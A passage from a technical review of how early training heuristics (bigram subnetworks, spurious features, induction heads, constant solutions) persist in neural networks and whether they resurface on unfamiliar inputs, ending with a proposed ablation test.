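Ablation provides better evidence that the subnetwork matters to the trained model. When Chang and Bergen switched off the subnetwork, the models could no longer write coherent text, and GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. Switching off the same number of random weights, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. However, they did not match the random weights to the subnetwork's in magnitude, so the search's tendency to select large weights could explain part of the difference.

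They also trained masks to imitate the full model instead of the bigram table. When these masks could keep only a few parameters, their predictions were closer to the bigram table's than to the full model's. In Pythia 1B, one such mask contained 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times as much as expected by chance. Because this mask was not trained to match the bigram table, the overlap suggests that the bigram subnetwork is more than an arbitrary set of parameters that happens to reproduce the table's predictions. But a tiny subnetwork could also rely on word pairs for the same reason that a barely trained model does, because they are a simple way to reduce the loss a great deal.

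Ablating the bigram subnetwork made the model's ordinary predictions collapse, so the rest of the model still depends on it. If the subnetwork were an idle backup, ablating it would have caused errors only when the model needed to fall back on it.

The bigram subnetwork may convert vectors that represent the current token into vectors that represent a prediction of the next one. Chang and Bergen measured how far a layer's vectors would have to rotate to line up with the model's final vectors. In the bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M, the first layer reduced the typical angle from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees, and the full models showed a similar change. Later layers have presumably adapted to input in this form, so without it they could fail even on predictions unrelated to word pairs.

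Removing the bigram subnetwork makes the model fail on every text, so ablation is a poor test of whether the model falls back on bigram predictions when text is unfamiliar. The model would lose its simple behaviour on unfamiliar text whether or not the subnetwork was responsible for it. The damage also doesn't show that the full model first makes a bigram prediction and then corrects it, and Chang and Bergen don't claim this. Researchers would need a more precise intervention. For example, they could edit the subnetwork so that it no longer links "Barack" to "Obama" but otherwise works normally, then check whether the model also stops making this prediction on unfamiliar text.

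### Spurious features that remain

In a smaller network, researchers can see which neurons implement the early strategy. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons on lists of values, each +1 or −1. In one task, the label was the product of ten of the values (the core feature). The product of four other values (the spurious feature) matched the label in, for example, 90 per cent of cases. The network received new examples at every step, so it could not memorise them.

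As expected, the network learned the four-value product first. Let λ now be the proportion of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Once the network uses the spurious feature as well as it can, the gradient towards the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be if the spurious feature were uninformative. This factor is 0.36 when λ = 0.9 and 0.04 when λ = 0.99. The core feature therefore takes longer to learn, but the network eventually learned it perfectly even at λ = 0.99.

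Different neurons learned the two features. Almost all the neurons specialised in the spurious feature kept their large weights on its four values, while others gradually developed large weights on the ten core values. Qiu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a neuron with large enough spurious weights receives no gradient towards the core feature, so training leaves it in its original role. In the transformers trained on Markov chains, by contrast, the first attention layer switched from one strategy to the other.

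Qiu and colleagues tested whether the spurious feature could still be decoded from the network by training new output layers to predict it, using balanced data in which it agreed with the label half the time. When the original correlation was strong, the feature remained easy to decode long after the network had learned the core feature, and the original output weights from the spurious neurons stayed stable. When the correlation was weaker, with λ at about 0.6, the network gradually forgot the feature.

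A simple calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose the core feature adds a score of C to the correct answer, and the spurious feature adds S to whichever answer it favours. The correct answer's lead is C + S when the features agree and C − S when they don't, so the average loss is

λ log(1 + e^−(C + S)) + (1 − λ) log(1 + e^−(C − S)).

If λ = 0.9 and the network has not learned the core feature (C = 0), the best value of S is about 2.2. At C = 3, it is still about 1.2. The network now gets every example right, because the core feature outweighs the spurious one when they disagree, but the spurious feature continues to lower the average loss by making the network more confident in the 90 per cent of cases where they agree. If λ = 0.6, the best value of S is only about 0.4 at C = 0 and falls towards 0.2 as C grows.

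Qiu and colleagues say that the spurious contribution, S, would disappear if the core feature's strength, C, became infinite. But for any finite C, their formula gives a best value of S that is more than half its original size. The spurious feature therefore still affects the network's score, even though it no longer determines the answer.

### Why retraining the last layer helps

A network that still uses a spurious feature can fail when the feature's correlation with the label changes. One remedy is to retrain only the output layer on balanced data. This takes much less compute than training a new network, and it works because the hidden layers already contain the core feature.

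In the four-value and ten-value task, retraining reduced the average output weight of the spurious neurons from 0.97 to 0.01. The average weight of the core neurons also fell, from 1.53 to 0.57, but it was now 57 times that of the spurious neurons, up from 1.6 times. On balanced data, the spurious feature is right only half the time, so using it doesn't make the new output layer more accurate. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data with a strong penalty on large weights also helped, but less.

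Retraining the last layer stops the network's output from depending on the spurious feature, but the hidden neurons still compute it, and another output layer could use it again. A network can therefore pass a behavioural test for reliance on a spurious feature while keeping nearly everything it would need to rely on that feature again.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for separate groups of neurons in image classifiers. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. A new output layer for identifying the bird relied mainly on 135 neurons, and another for identifying the background relied mainly on 72. Only 6 neurons were in both groups, and removing them had little effect on either layer. This is weaker evidence than the results from the small networks, because an output layer that uses few neurons might not use others that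 carry both kinds of information.

A network can learn parts of the spurious feature and the intended one at the same time, as happened when both were versions of staircase functions. An early checkpoint may therefore not isolate the spurious strategy, which is a problem for methods that use the checkpoint's mistakes to find examples where the spurious feature fails. On a difficult staircase task, two such methods selected examples that overlapped poorly with the ones they were meant to find.

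### When the simple feature is always right

Retraining the output layer can help only if the network has learned the core feature, and it may never learn that feature if a simpler one always predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either part was enough to predict the label.

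Four standard convolutional networks were trained on images that each contained a digit and a vehicle, either of which could be used to predict the label. The networks relied entirely on the digits. Replacing the vehicles with random ones did not change their accuracy, while replacing the digits reduced it to chance. One of these networks could classify the vehicles with 95.4 per cent accuracy when they were the only clue, so the vehicles were not too difficult to learn. In a similar experiment with artificial data, a network used one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones, even though each of those predicted the label perfectly.

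The factor 4λ(1 − λ) helps explain this, because it is zero when λ = 1. As the network becomes more confident in a simple feature that never fails, the gradient towards any other feature disappears. But in Qiu and colleagues' tasks, the simple feature has exceptions, which maintain a gradient towards the core feature.

Replacing parts of the input shows only which parts affect the output, so the hidden layers of the image classifiers could still have contained unused information about the vehicles. But for a simpler task and a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the complex feature hardly move from their starting values. That network has no unused complex strategy to recover, so a new output layer would not help much.

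Networks can keep relying on a simple feature even when it sometimes fails. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the simple feature could predict the label with at most 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex feature could predict it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new examples.

Differences in the training data probably explain why this result seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' results. Shah and colleagues used a fixed set of examples, and their networks classified at least 98 per cent of them correctly. The networks had apparently memorised many of the exceptions, which would leave little error to drive learning of the complex features. Many of Qiu and colleagues' networks also failed to learn the core feature well when data were limited.

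### Induction heads that change their function

Training can also convert an early mechanism into part of a later one, as it did with the shared layers in the character-labelling task. A similar change seems to happen in the mechanisms language models use to learn from examples in a prompt. Given "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", a model can infer that it should answer "Italy" with "Rome". Some attention heads produce a function vector, which represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

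Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identified these heads by giving models prompts with shuffled answers. They replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased. They then tracked these heads and induction heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models.

Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction behaviour weakened as their contribution to function vectors grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

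In the finished models, induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate groups. Ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' ability to learn tasks from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did little more damage than ablating random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed active.

This challenges the claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, but the two studies measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a longer context helps a model predict ordinary text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

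Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads make function-vector heads easier to learn. They also consider another explanation, that induction heads which become function-vector heads still copy but now do other things too, so copying takes up less of their attention. They argue against this explanation by noting that function-vector heads with low induction scores are still important for learning tasks. This shows that such heads are useful without much copying, but not that the converted heads have lost the ability to copy. Researchers could test this by switching off the other induction heads and checking whether the converted heads still copy. They would have to suppress induction heads during training to find out whether these heads are a necessary first step.

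### Features followed across checkpoints

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks features, directions in a model's activations that correspond to patterns such as plural nouns. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one list of features for many checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint has its own vector for every feature, and a vector close to zero means the feature is largely absent there.

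The crosscoders covered 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the randomly initialised network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000. In the smaller model, these later features typically appeared in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Since 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, these features lasted for almost all of the remaining training.

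A feature could persist while its direction changed. Around step 1,000, most feature directions became almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, then changed more slowly. A detector fitted before then would probably miss the same feature afterwards.

These results provide little evidence about whether the n-gram strategies survived, because the models' predictions had already come close to the unigram and bigram frequencies before most of the features formed. Ge and colleagues think the models first learn rough statistics without forming distinct features. If so, a crosscoder could track the later features well and still miss the early strategy.

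The features behind a single ability can also change during training. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or where those phrases end. Three of these later features each made the largest contribution at different times.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much each feature affected Pythia 1B's choice between singular and plural verbs after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Detectors for particular word fragments were important early, and detectors for broader categories, such as plural nouns for people, later replaced many of them. But a few features, including a detector for the fragment "man", mattered at the first and last checkpoints and much less in between.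 The "man" detector had 52 per cent of its total effect across the three checkpoints at the first, 1 per cent at the second and 46 per cent at the third.

This looks like an early heuristic that lost its influence and then regained it, but the evidence is limited. Such features were rare and mostly hard to interpret. Bayazit and colleagues' measure also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so the "man" detector could have improved the model's predictions early in training and worsened them later. And because a crosscoder matches features by when they activate, the detector could have depended on different parameters at each checkpoint.

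## What networks do on unfamiliar inputs

Bigram subnetworks and retained spurious features show that an early heuristic can survive in a trained network's parameters, though it might never affect the network's answers again. If early heuristics do affect answers again, they are most likely to do so on unfamiliar inputs, which contain little that later strategies can use. Networks often behave more simply on such inputs, but it is much harder to show that the parameters encoding the early heuristics are responsible.

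### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to become more alike and to approach the optimal constant solution, the best prediction that ignores the input. This pattern is more regular than the erratic, confidently wrong behavior many researchers expect on unfamiliar inputs.

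They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on shifted data. For example, a network trained on ordinary photographs had to classify sketches. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the training data from the test data. It scored 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. As this score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant solution, in both convolutional networks and transformers and with three loss functions.

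The shift score measures how recognisable the test data are, which is not quite the same as their difficulty. A test set containing only one kind of training image would get a high score even if the network handled it well. The result for reviews is also weaker than the results for images, because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident about examples they get wrong, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions closer to the constant solution.

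When all classes are equally common, the constant solution gives each the same probability, but so would a network whose scores shrank towards zero. Networks that predict a number together with a standard deviation can be used to tell these two explanations apart. Their constant solution has a large standard deviation, because a single prediction has to cover every training example. The predicted standard deviation rose as the shift increased, whereas it would have fallen if outputs had merely shrunk.

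How a network behaves when it reverts to a constant prediction depends on what it learned to predict. In one experiment, choosing the correct class out of ten earned 1 point, choosing a wrong class lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. For a network that predicts these rewards, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. This network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier did about equally well on familiar images but kept choosing classes on noisy ones, because its constant solution has no option to abstain.

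### How weak signals leave the bias terms in control

After training, the weights in each layer respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones that training inputs tend to occupy. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so their signal weakens as it passes through the layers. If each of five layers passed on 60 per cent as much of the signal as it does for a familiar input, the final signal would be about 8 per cent as strong as a familiar input's. The bias terms, which are constants that the layers add, do not weaken, so they dominate the output.

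Kang and colleagues found both parts of this mechanism in image classifiers. Rotating images or adding noise to them weakened the signal in later layers. When they calculated what a network would output if the signal near its end were zero, the result was close to the constant solution. They also proved, for a simplified kind of deep ReLU network, that inputs outside a narrow range of directions can produce only small outputs.

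Networks do not revert to the constant solution on every unfamiliar input. Adversarial images of handwritten digits, which are altered specifically to fool a network, moved a classifier's predictions away from the constant solution. They also produced stronger signals than the original images, as expected, because an attack searches for changes that the weights respond to. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted when the photographs were blurry but not when they contained impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. Its age estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The signal grew stronger here too, so both exceptions fit the mechanism.

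Networks that predict an unbounded number can behave differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to calculate x² for values between −3 and 3, then tested them between −6 and 6. Outside the training range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line. If its slope at x = 3 is about 6, it predicts roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the correct 36. The error grows with distance from the training range. A network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

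Rocha and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the results on images, because probabilities can't exceed 1, normalisation layers limit the size of signals, and images have many dimensions in which an unfamiliar input can miss the directions that the weights respond to. They therefore restrict their claim about growing errors to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. Normalisation is probably the least important of these differences, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in image classifiers with and without it. The kind of shift may matter more, because doubling x roughly doubles the signal in a ReLU network, whereas blur changes the pattern of an image without making its pixels brighter than the maximum.

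### Whether the early constant returns

Networks also tend to learn the constant solution first, so reversion could well be that early solution resurfacing. The bias terms could be responsible both times. But there are several ways a network could produce the same constant early in training and on unfamiliar inputs without having kept it in between.

A network may or may not return to its early constant solution on unfamiliar inputs, possibly depending on whether that solution came from bias terms or from similarities between the training inputs. In the linear networks of Rubruck and colleagues, the constant component contributes in proportion to how well an input matches the average training input. If that component relies on features that all the training images share, an unfamiliar image without those features gets less of the constant. A network without bias terms could therefore learn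 the constant solution first and never return to it on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers could check this with a dataset of 70 per cent cat images and 30 per cent dog images. As the signal fades, both scores in a network without bias terms should move towards zero, making cats and dogs equally probable. In a network with bias terms, the probabilities should move towards 70 per cent for cats and 30 per cent for dogs.

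Even where bias terms are responsible for a network's constant output on unfamiliar inputs, their values may have changed during training. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analysed, the bias reflects all the training examples early on, but its final value depends only on the hardest examples, those the network classifies by the smallest margin. If 70 per cent of all images showed cats but the hardest ones were split evenly between the two classes, the final bias would favour neither class. In this theory, the constant output at the end of training therefore matches the overall label frequencies only if the hardest examples have the same mix of labels. The proof covers a single bias term in the last layer, in the limit of long training, so it may not describe ordinary networks well.

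Changing the data partway through training would show whether the early values survive. Researchers could train a network on 70 per cent cats until it has learned the constant solution, then switch to 70 per cent dogs. If the finished network reverted to predicting 70 per cent cats on unfamiliar images, it would have kept the early constant. If it reverted to predicting 70 per cent dogs, later training would have rewritten the constant, even if the same bias terms produced the new one.

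Language models provide direct evidence that a network can learn a fallback late. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Between runs, they changed only the answers to questions the pretrained model had trouble with. On unfamiliar new questions, the model's predictions approached the distribution of those answers, whether they were split evenly between B and C or spread evenly from A to D.

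They found the same thing with trivia questions. When they labeled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave this answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead put the same number of these labels on randomly chosen training questions, the model gave the answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Reinforcement learning could also change the fallback. Models gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. When they also lost 3 points for abstaining, they guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when there was no penalty for abstaining, they abstained. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. In all these experiments, the model fell back on the best single response to the questions it could not answer during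 fine-tuning. The choice of fallback therefore did not come from early pretraining, though the model may have used parameters learned much earlier to carry it out.

### From repetition to invented facts

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied three things a language model can do when it lacks a fact, other than give a constant answer. The model can repeat something it has already written, produce degenerate text (which rephrases earlier text or follows a repetitive pattern), or invent a plausible but false answer.

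To make the models uncertain, the researchers asked for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The main test had 95 list questions of this kind. Other tests used 100 list questions based on Wikipedia, versions of such questions with fictitious names, and biographies of people and other subjects with different levels of fame. They classified each answer as correct, invented or repeated, and usually used greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most likely token at every step.

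Smaller Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also more invented ones. The 6.9-billion-parameter model changed in a similar way during training. It mainly repeated answers after 2 to 4 billion tokens, then repeated less and invented more as training continued. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions usually had a similar effect, but Llama 3 70B gave fewer answers of every kind afterward because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

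On questions about fictitious subjects, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15 per cent of their answers, and larger ones invented over 30 per cent. None of them abstained. Less repetition partly explains the increase. When no correct answer exists and a model keeps adding to its list, every new answer is invented, so a model that repeats itself less will almost always invent more.

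The models also behaved this way when the prompt gave no number instead of asking for 25 answers. The average number of repetitions fell from 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while the number of inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition but led to more inventions and fewer correct answers. Telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more.

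Within a single output, the order was reversed. Pythia 12B almost always began with correct answers, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. The order was far from random for every combination of model and dataset, but the counting method accounts for some of this, since an answer can only count as a repetition if it has already appeared.

The evidence that degenerate text is a middle stage comes mainly from longer outputs, because the comparisons by size and training counted only repetitions and inventions. Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia articles typically scored 0.7 to 0.8 over passages of up to 512 tokens. Biographies by weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and those by stronger models declined more slowly. The text became repetitive gradually, with no clear boundary between the stages.

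These results don't fit a simple version of resurfacing, because a large, fully trained model usually falls back on plausible inventions, which its early checkpoints rarely produced. The later return to repetition is a better candidate for resurfacing, since small transformers and barely trained language models also repeat themselves during loss plateaus. But Pythia 6.9B was repeating whole answers at around the time induction heads usually form in language models, which suggests copying from the context rather than the cruder repetition of a single token. Ivgi and colleagues did not examine the models' parameters, so they could not tell whether the same mechanism caused repetition early in training and at the end of a long list.

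### Whether the order holds in newer models

Among newer models that reason at length before answering, the weaker ones also seem to repeat themselves more. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested such models on competition mathematics problems and counted an output as a loop if some 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 per cent of its outputs and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 per cent. A small OpenThinker model looped more often on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent).

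Stronger models can also get stuck repeating text. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in a programming tool. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes outputs from several open models that include a reason to stop, such as confusion or repetition, but then continue to loop.

Language models can also repeat themselves on familiar inputs. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025), Pythia models continued the openings of 16,000 ordinary sentences from the kind of text they had trained on. With greedy decoding, 82 per cent of the continuations ended up repeating. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that when models wrote without a topic, 6.8 per cent of outputs were degenerate. The rate ranged from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek models to 10.3 per cent for Qwen models.

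Mahaut and Franzon also made the models produce the same repeated text by including it twice in the prompt. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two attention heads contributed to repetition both in this case and after ordinary openings, but others contributed in only one. A head in layer 8 strongly promoted repetition after ordinary openings and suppressed it when the prompt already contained the repeated text. The model's confidence was high from the start after ordinary openings but rose only gradually when the prompt contained the repeated text. Identical outputs from the same trained model can therefore have partly different causes.

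The link between model size and invention has held up less well. *HalluLens* (2025) tests whether models accept things that researchers made up as real. Larger models within a family generally did better, though not in every family. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11.5 per cent of them, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 66.9 per cent. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a similar test with programming requests. When requests involved plausible but nonexistent things, such as software packages, the rate of invention fell from 88 per cent among the smallest models to 61 per cent among the largest. This trend was not statistically significant, and the largest models still invented details for 85 per cent of requests about two common kinds of package.

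Newer models also don't clearly invent fewer packages when they write code. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models invented between 3.6 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 per cent (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a 2024 study invented 3.6 per cent. But GPT-5.4-mini declined to answer 31.5 per cent of the prompts, while the Pythia models never declined when Ivgi and colleagues asked them about fictitious subjects.

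Refusal is therefore another possible fallback, so a model that repeats less does not necessarily invent more. In these newer tests, smaller models still loop more, but larger models don't generally invent more. None of the newer studies counted repetition, degenerate text and invention in the same outputs, so their full order remains untested on newer models.

### Frequent answers to rare problems

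Language models lean towards frequent outputs even when a task has one correct answer. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "stay" into "tubz". Anyone who knows the rule can decode the message without considering which words are common. But *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models will decode probable messages more accurately than improbable ones, because they were trained to predict the next word.

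The paper also predicts that models will do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones. For example, internet users often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so a model should decode that shift better than a shift of 12. The probability of the encoded text should also matter, but less than the probability of the answer.

Training a model to reason does not remove the effect of answer probability. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92 per cent of shift ciphers correctly when the answers were the most probable and 47 per cent when they were the least probable. The model also used more tokens when the answers were improbable. The same pattern appeared when o1 had to decode Pig Latin, swap certain words or reverse a list, though it often did better than earlier models. o1 was one of the first reasoning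 models, so the effect may be weaker in current ones.

This may come from a calculation the model always uses, rather than a separate strategy that takes over when decoding fails. The model could combine evidence from the cipher with each answer's probability in ordinary text, much as interpolation combines long and short contexts. Suppose the cipher makes a rare word 10 times as likely as a common one, but the common word is 100 times as likely in ordinary text. The combined evidence favours the common word by 10 to 1. If the cipher favoured the rare word by more than 100 to 1, the same calculation would give the correct answer.

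Researchers can isolate a model's default bias by giving it inputs that contain no evidence for one answer over another. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes ciphers designed to favour no particular shift. The shift in a model's answer then reflects its default bias. Repeating this test at many checkpoints would show when the bias formed.

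*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that as a model becomes less confident, its predictions tend to get closer to the overall token frequencies. The paper also identifies individual neurons that directly move the output towards or away from those frequencies, so this fallback to something like a unigram prediction has a known mechanism. The fallback is an early strategy resurfacing if these neurons carried the unigram strategy early in training, but not if they formed later to regulate confidence.

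### Three explanations of fallback

If old strategies do resurface, the simplest explanation is that the early parameters still contain them and take over when later parameters contribute little. The linear network with a first-layer bias works this way. Larger networks also retain usable information about word pairs and spurious features, which an old strategy could use. But fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues show that a network's fallback can come from new training data. Ungrokking may also involve a new memorising circuit rather than the original one.

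Another explanation is that the network's final computation degrades into something simple. The weakening signals in image classifiers are good evidence for this. Language models may degrade in a similar way. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the first layers of a language model favour frequent tokens, because they have little information about the context, and that later layers replace these guesses with more suitable ones. If an unfamiliar text weakened the later layers' contributions, the frequent tokens would remain. These guesses come early in the computation of a single prediction, but the model did not necessarily learn to make them early in training.

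Finally, a simple guess may be the best response to uncertainty. Pipis and colleagues prove this for a model that can't tell several correct actions apart. Suppose the right move is one of five equally common steps forward in 70 per cent of cases, and the model can't work out which. In the other 30 per cent, the right move is to go back to the start. The model minimises its loss by giving each of the five steps a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and going back a probability of 0.3. With greedy decoding, it goes back every time and gets stuck in a loop, even though a step forward is usually correct.

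This explanation works best when training includes problems the network can't solve. Language models constantly encounter such problems, because text is full of names and facts that nobody could predict from the context. But the image classifiers were trained only on clean images, so training didn't directly reward cautious responses to noise. Weakening signals are therefore a better explanation for their behavior.

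All three explanations could be true of one network. Training might teach it a good guess, early parameters might store that guess, and weakening signals might leave those parameters in control. The explanations still predict that different interventions will change the fallback:

| Explanation | What should change the fallback |
|---|---|
| Stored early parameters take over | Ablating the parameters that carried the early strategy |
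| The computation degrades | Strengthening the internal signal on unfamiliar inputs |
| A simple guess is the best response | Changing the answers or rewards for problems the network can't solve in training |

The fine-tuning experiments used the intervention in the last row, and it worked. Adversarial images provide indirect evidence for the middle row, since their signals were strong and the networks did not revert. Only the first row would establish resurfacing.

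### A test for resurfacing

To test whether parameters retained from early training cause a network to fall back on an early strategy, researchers would locate the subnetwork that implements the strategy at an early checkpoint. They would then ablate those same parameters in the finished network, rather than fitting a new mask, and check whether the network stops falling back on that strategy on unfamiliar inputs.

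Removing something like the bigram subnetwork ruins a model's output on every text, so the comparison needs a matched ablation. Researchers could gradually weaken the early subnetwork and, separately, another set of parameters of similar size in the same layers, until both changes raised the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. Any difference between their effects on unfamiliar text would then be more informative.

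They would also need to measure how often the network gives the early strategy's exact answer, since general damage could make its answers random. For example, suppose the finished network follows the early strategy on 60 per cent of unfamiliar inputs. If weakening the early subnetwork reduced this to 15 per cent and the matched ablation reduced it only to 55 per cent, that would be strong evidence of resurfacing. The possible outcomes are:

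| After weakening the early subnetwork | After the matched ablation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback disappears | Fallback remains | Resurfacing |
| Fallback disappears | Fallback disappears | General damage |
| Fallback remains | Fallback remains | Another source, or a second copy |
| Fallback becomes more common | Fallback remains | Later strategies depend on the early subnetwork |

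No study seems to have run this whole test yet, although a thorough literature search might find one. The closest is probably *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024), which examines BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, when two sentences share many words, one usually follows from the other. The models first learned to rely on this shortcut and later to handle many of its exceptions, such as "The doctor advised the president", which does not imply "The president advised the doctor".

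Bhaskar and colleagues searched for small subnetworks that performed well on ordinary sentence pairs. Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including the ones that followed the shortcut completely. The same nine were already in the subnetworks just before the model began to handle exceptions. Four of them attended to words that appeared in both sentences, as the shortcut requires.

When the researchers ablated three of the early heads together, the model followed the shortcut more often. If these heads caused the model to fall back on the shortcut, ablating them should have had the opposite effect. In one difficult category, which includes sentences such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", the model wrongly followed the shortcut about 67 per cent of the time before the ablation and 95 per cent after it. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, the figure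 rose from 13 to 96 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 83.3 to 80.4 per cent.

This corresponds to the last row of the table. The heads that formed the shortcut had become part of the mechanism for overcoming it, so removing them made the simple behaviour more common. Ablating one early head in layer 10 had the effect that resurfacing predicts, but the effect was small. Use of the shortcut fell from 67 to 61 per cent in the same category, and accuracy on ordinary pairs dropped by 1.8 points.

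Ablating heads outside the group one at a time had almost no effect on average. This is a useful control for ablating individual early heads, but not for ablating three at once, so general damage could account for part of the largest changes. The early heads were also early only relative to fine-tuning. Five of them reappeared in the core of a model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, which suggests that they may have detected shared words since BERT's pretraining. Researchers would have to look for them in pretraining checkpoints to find out.
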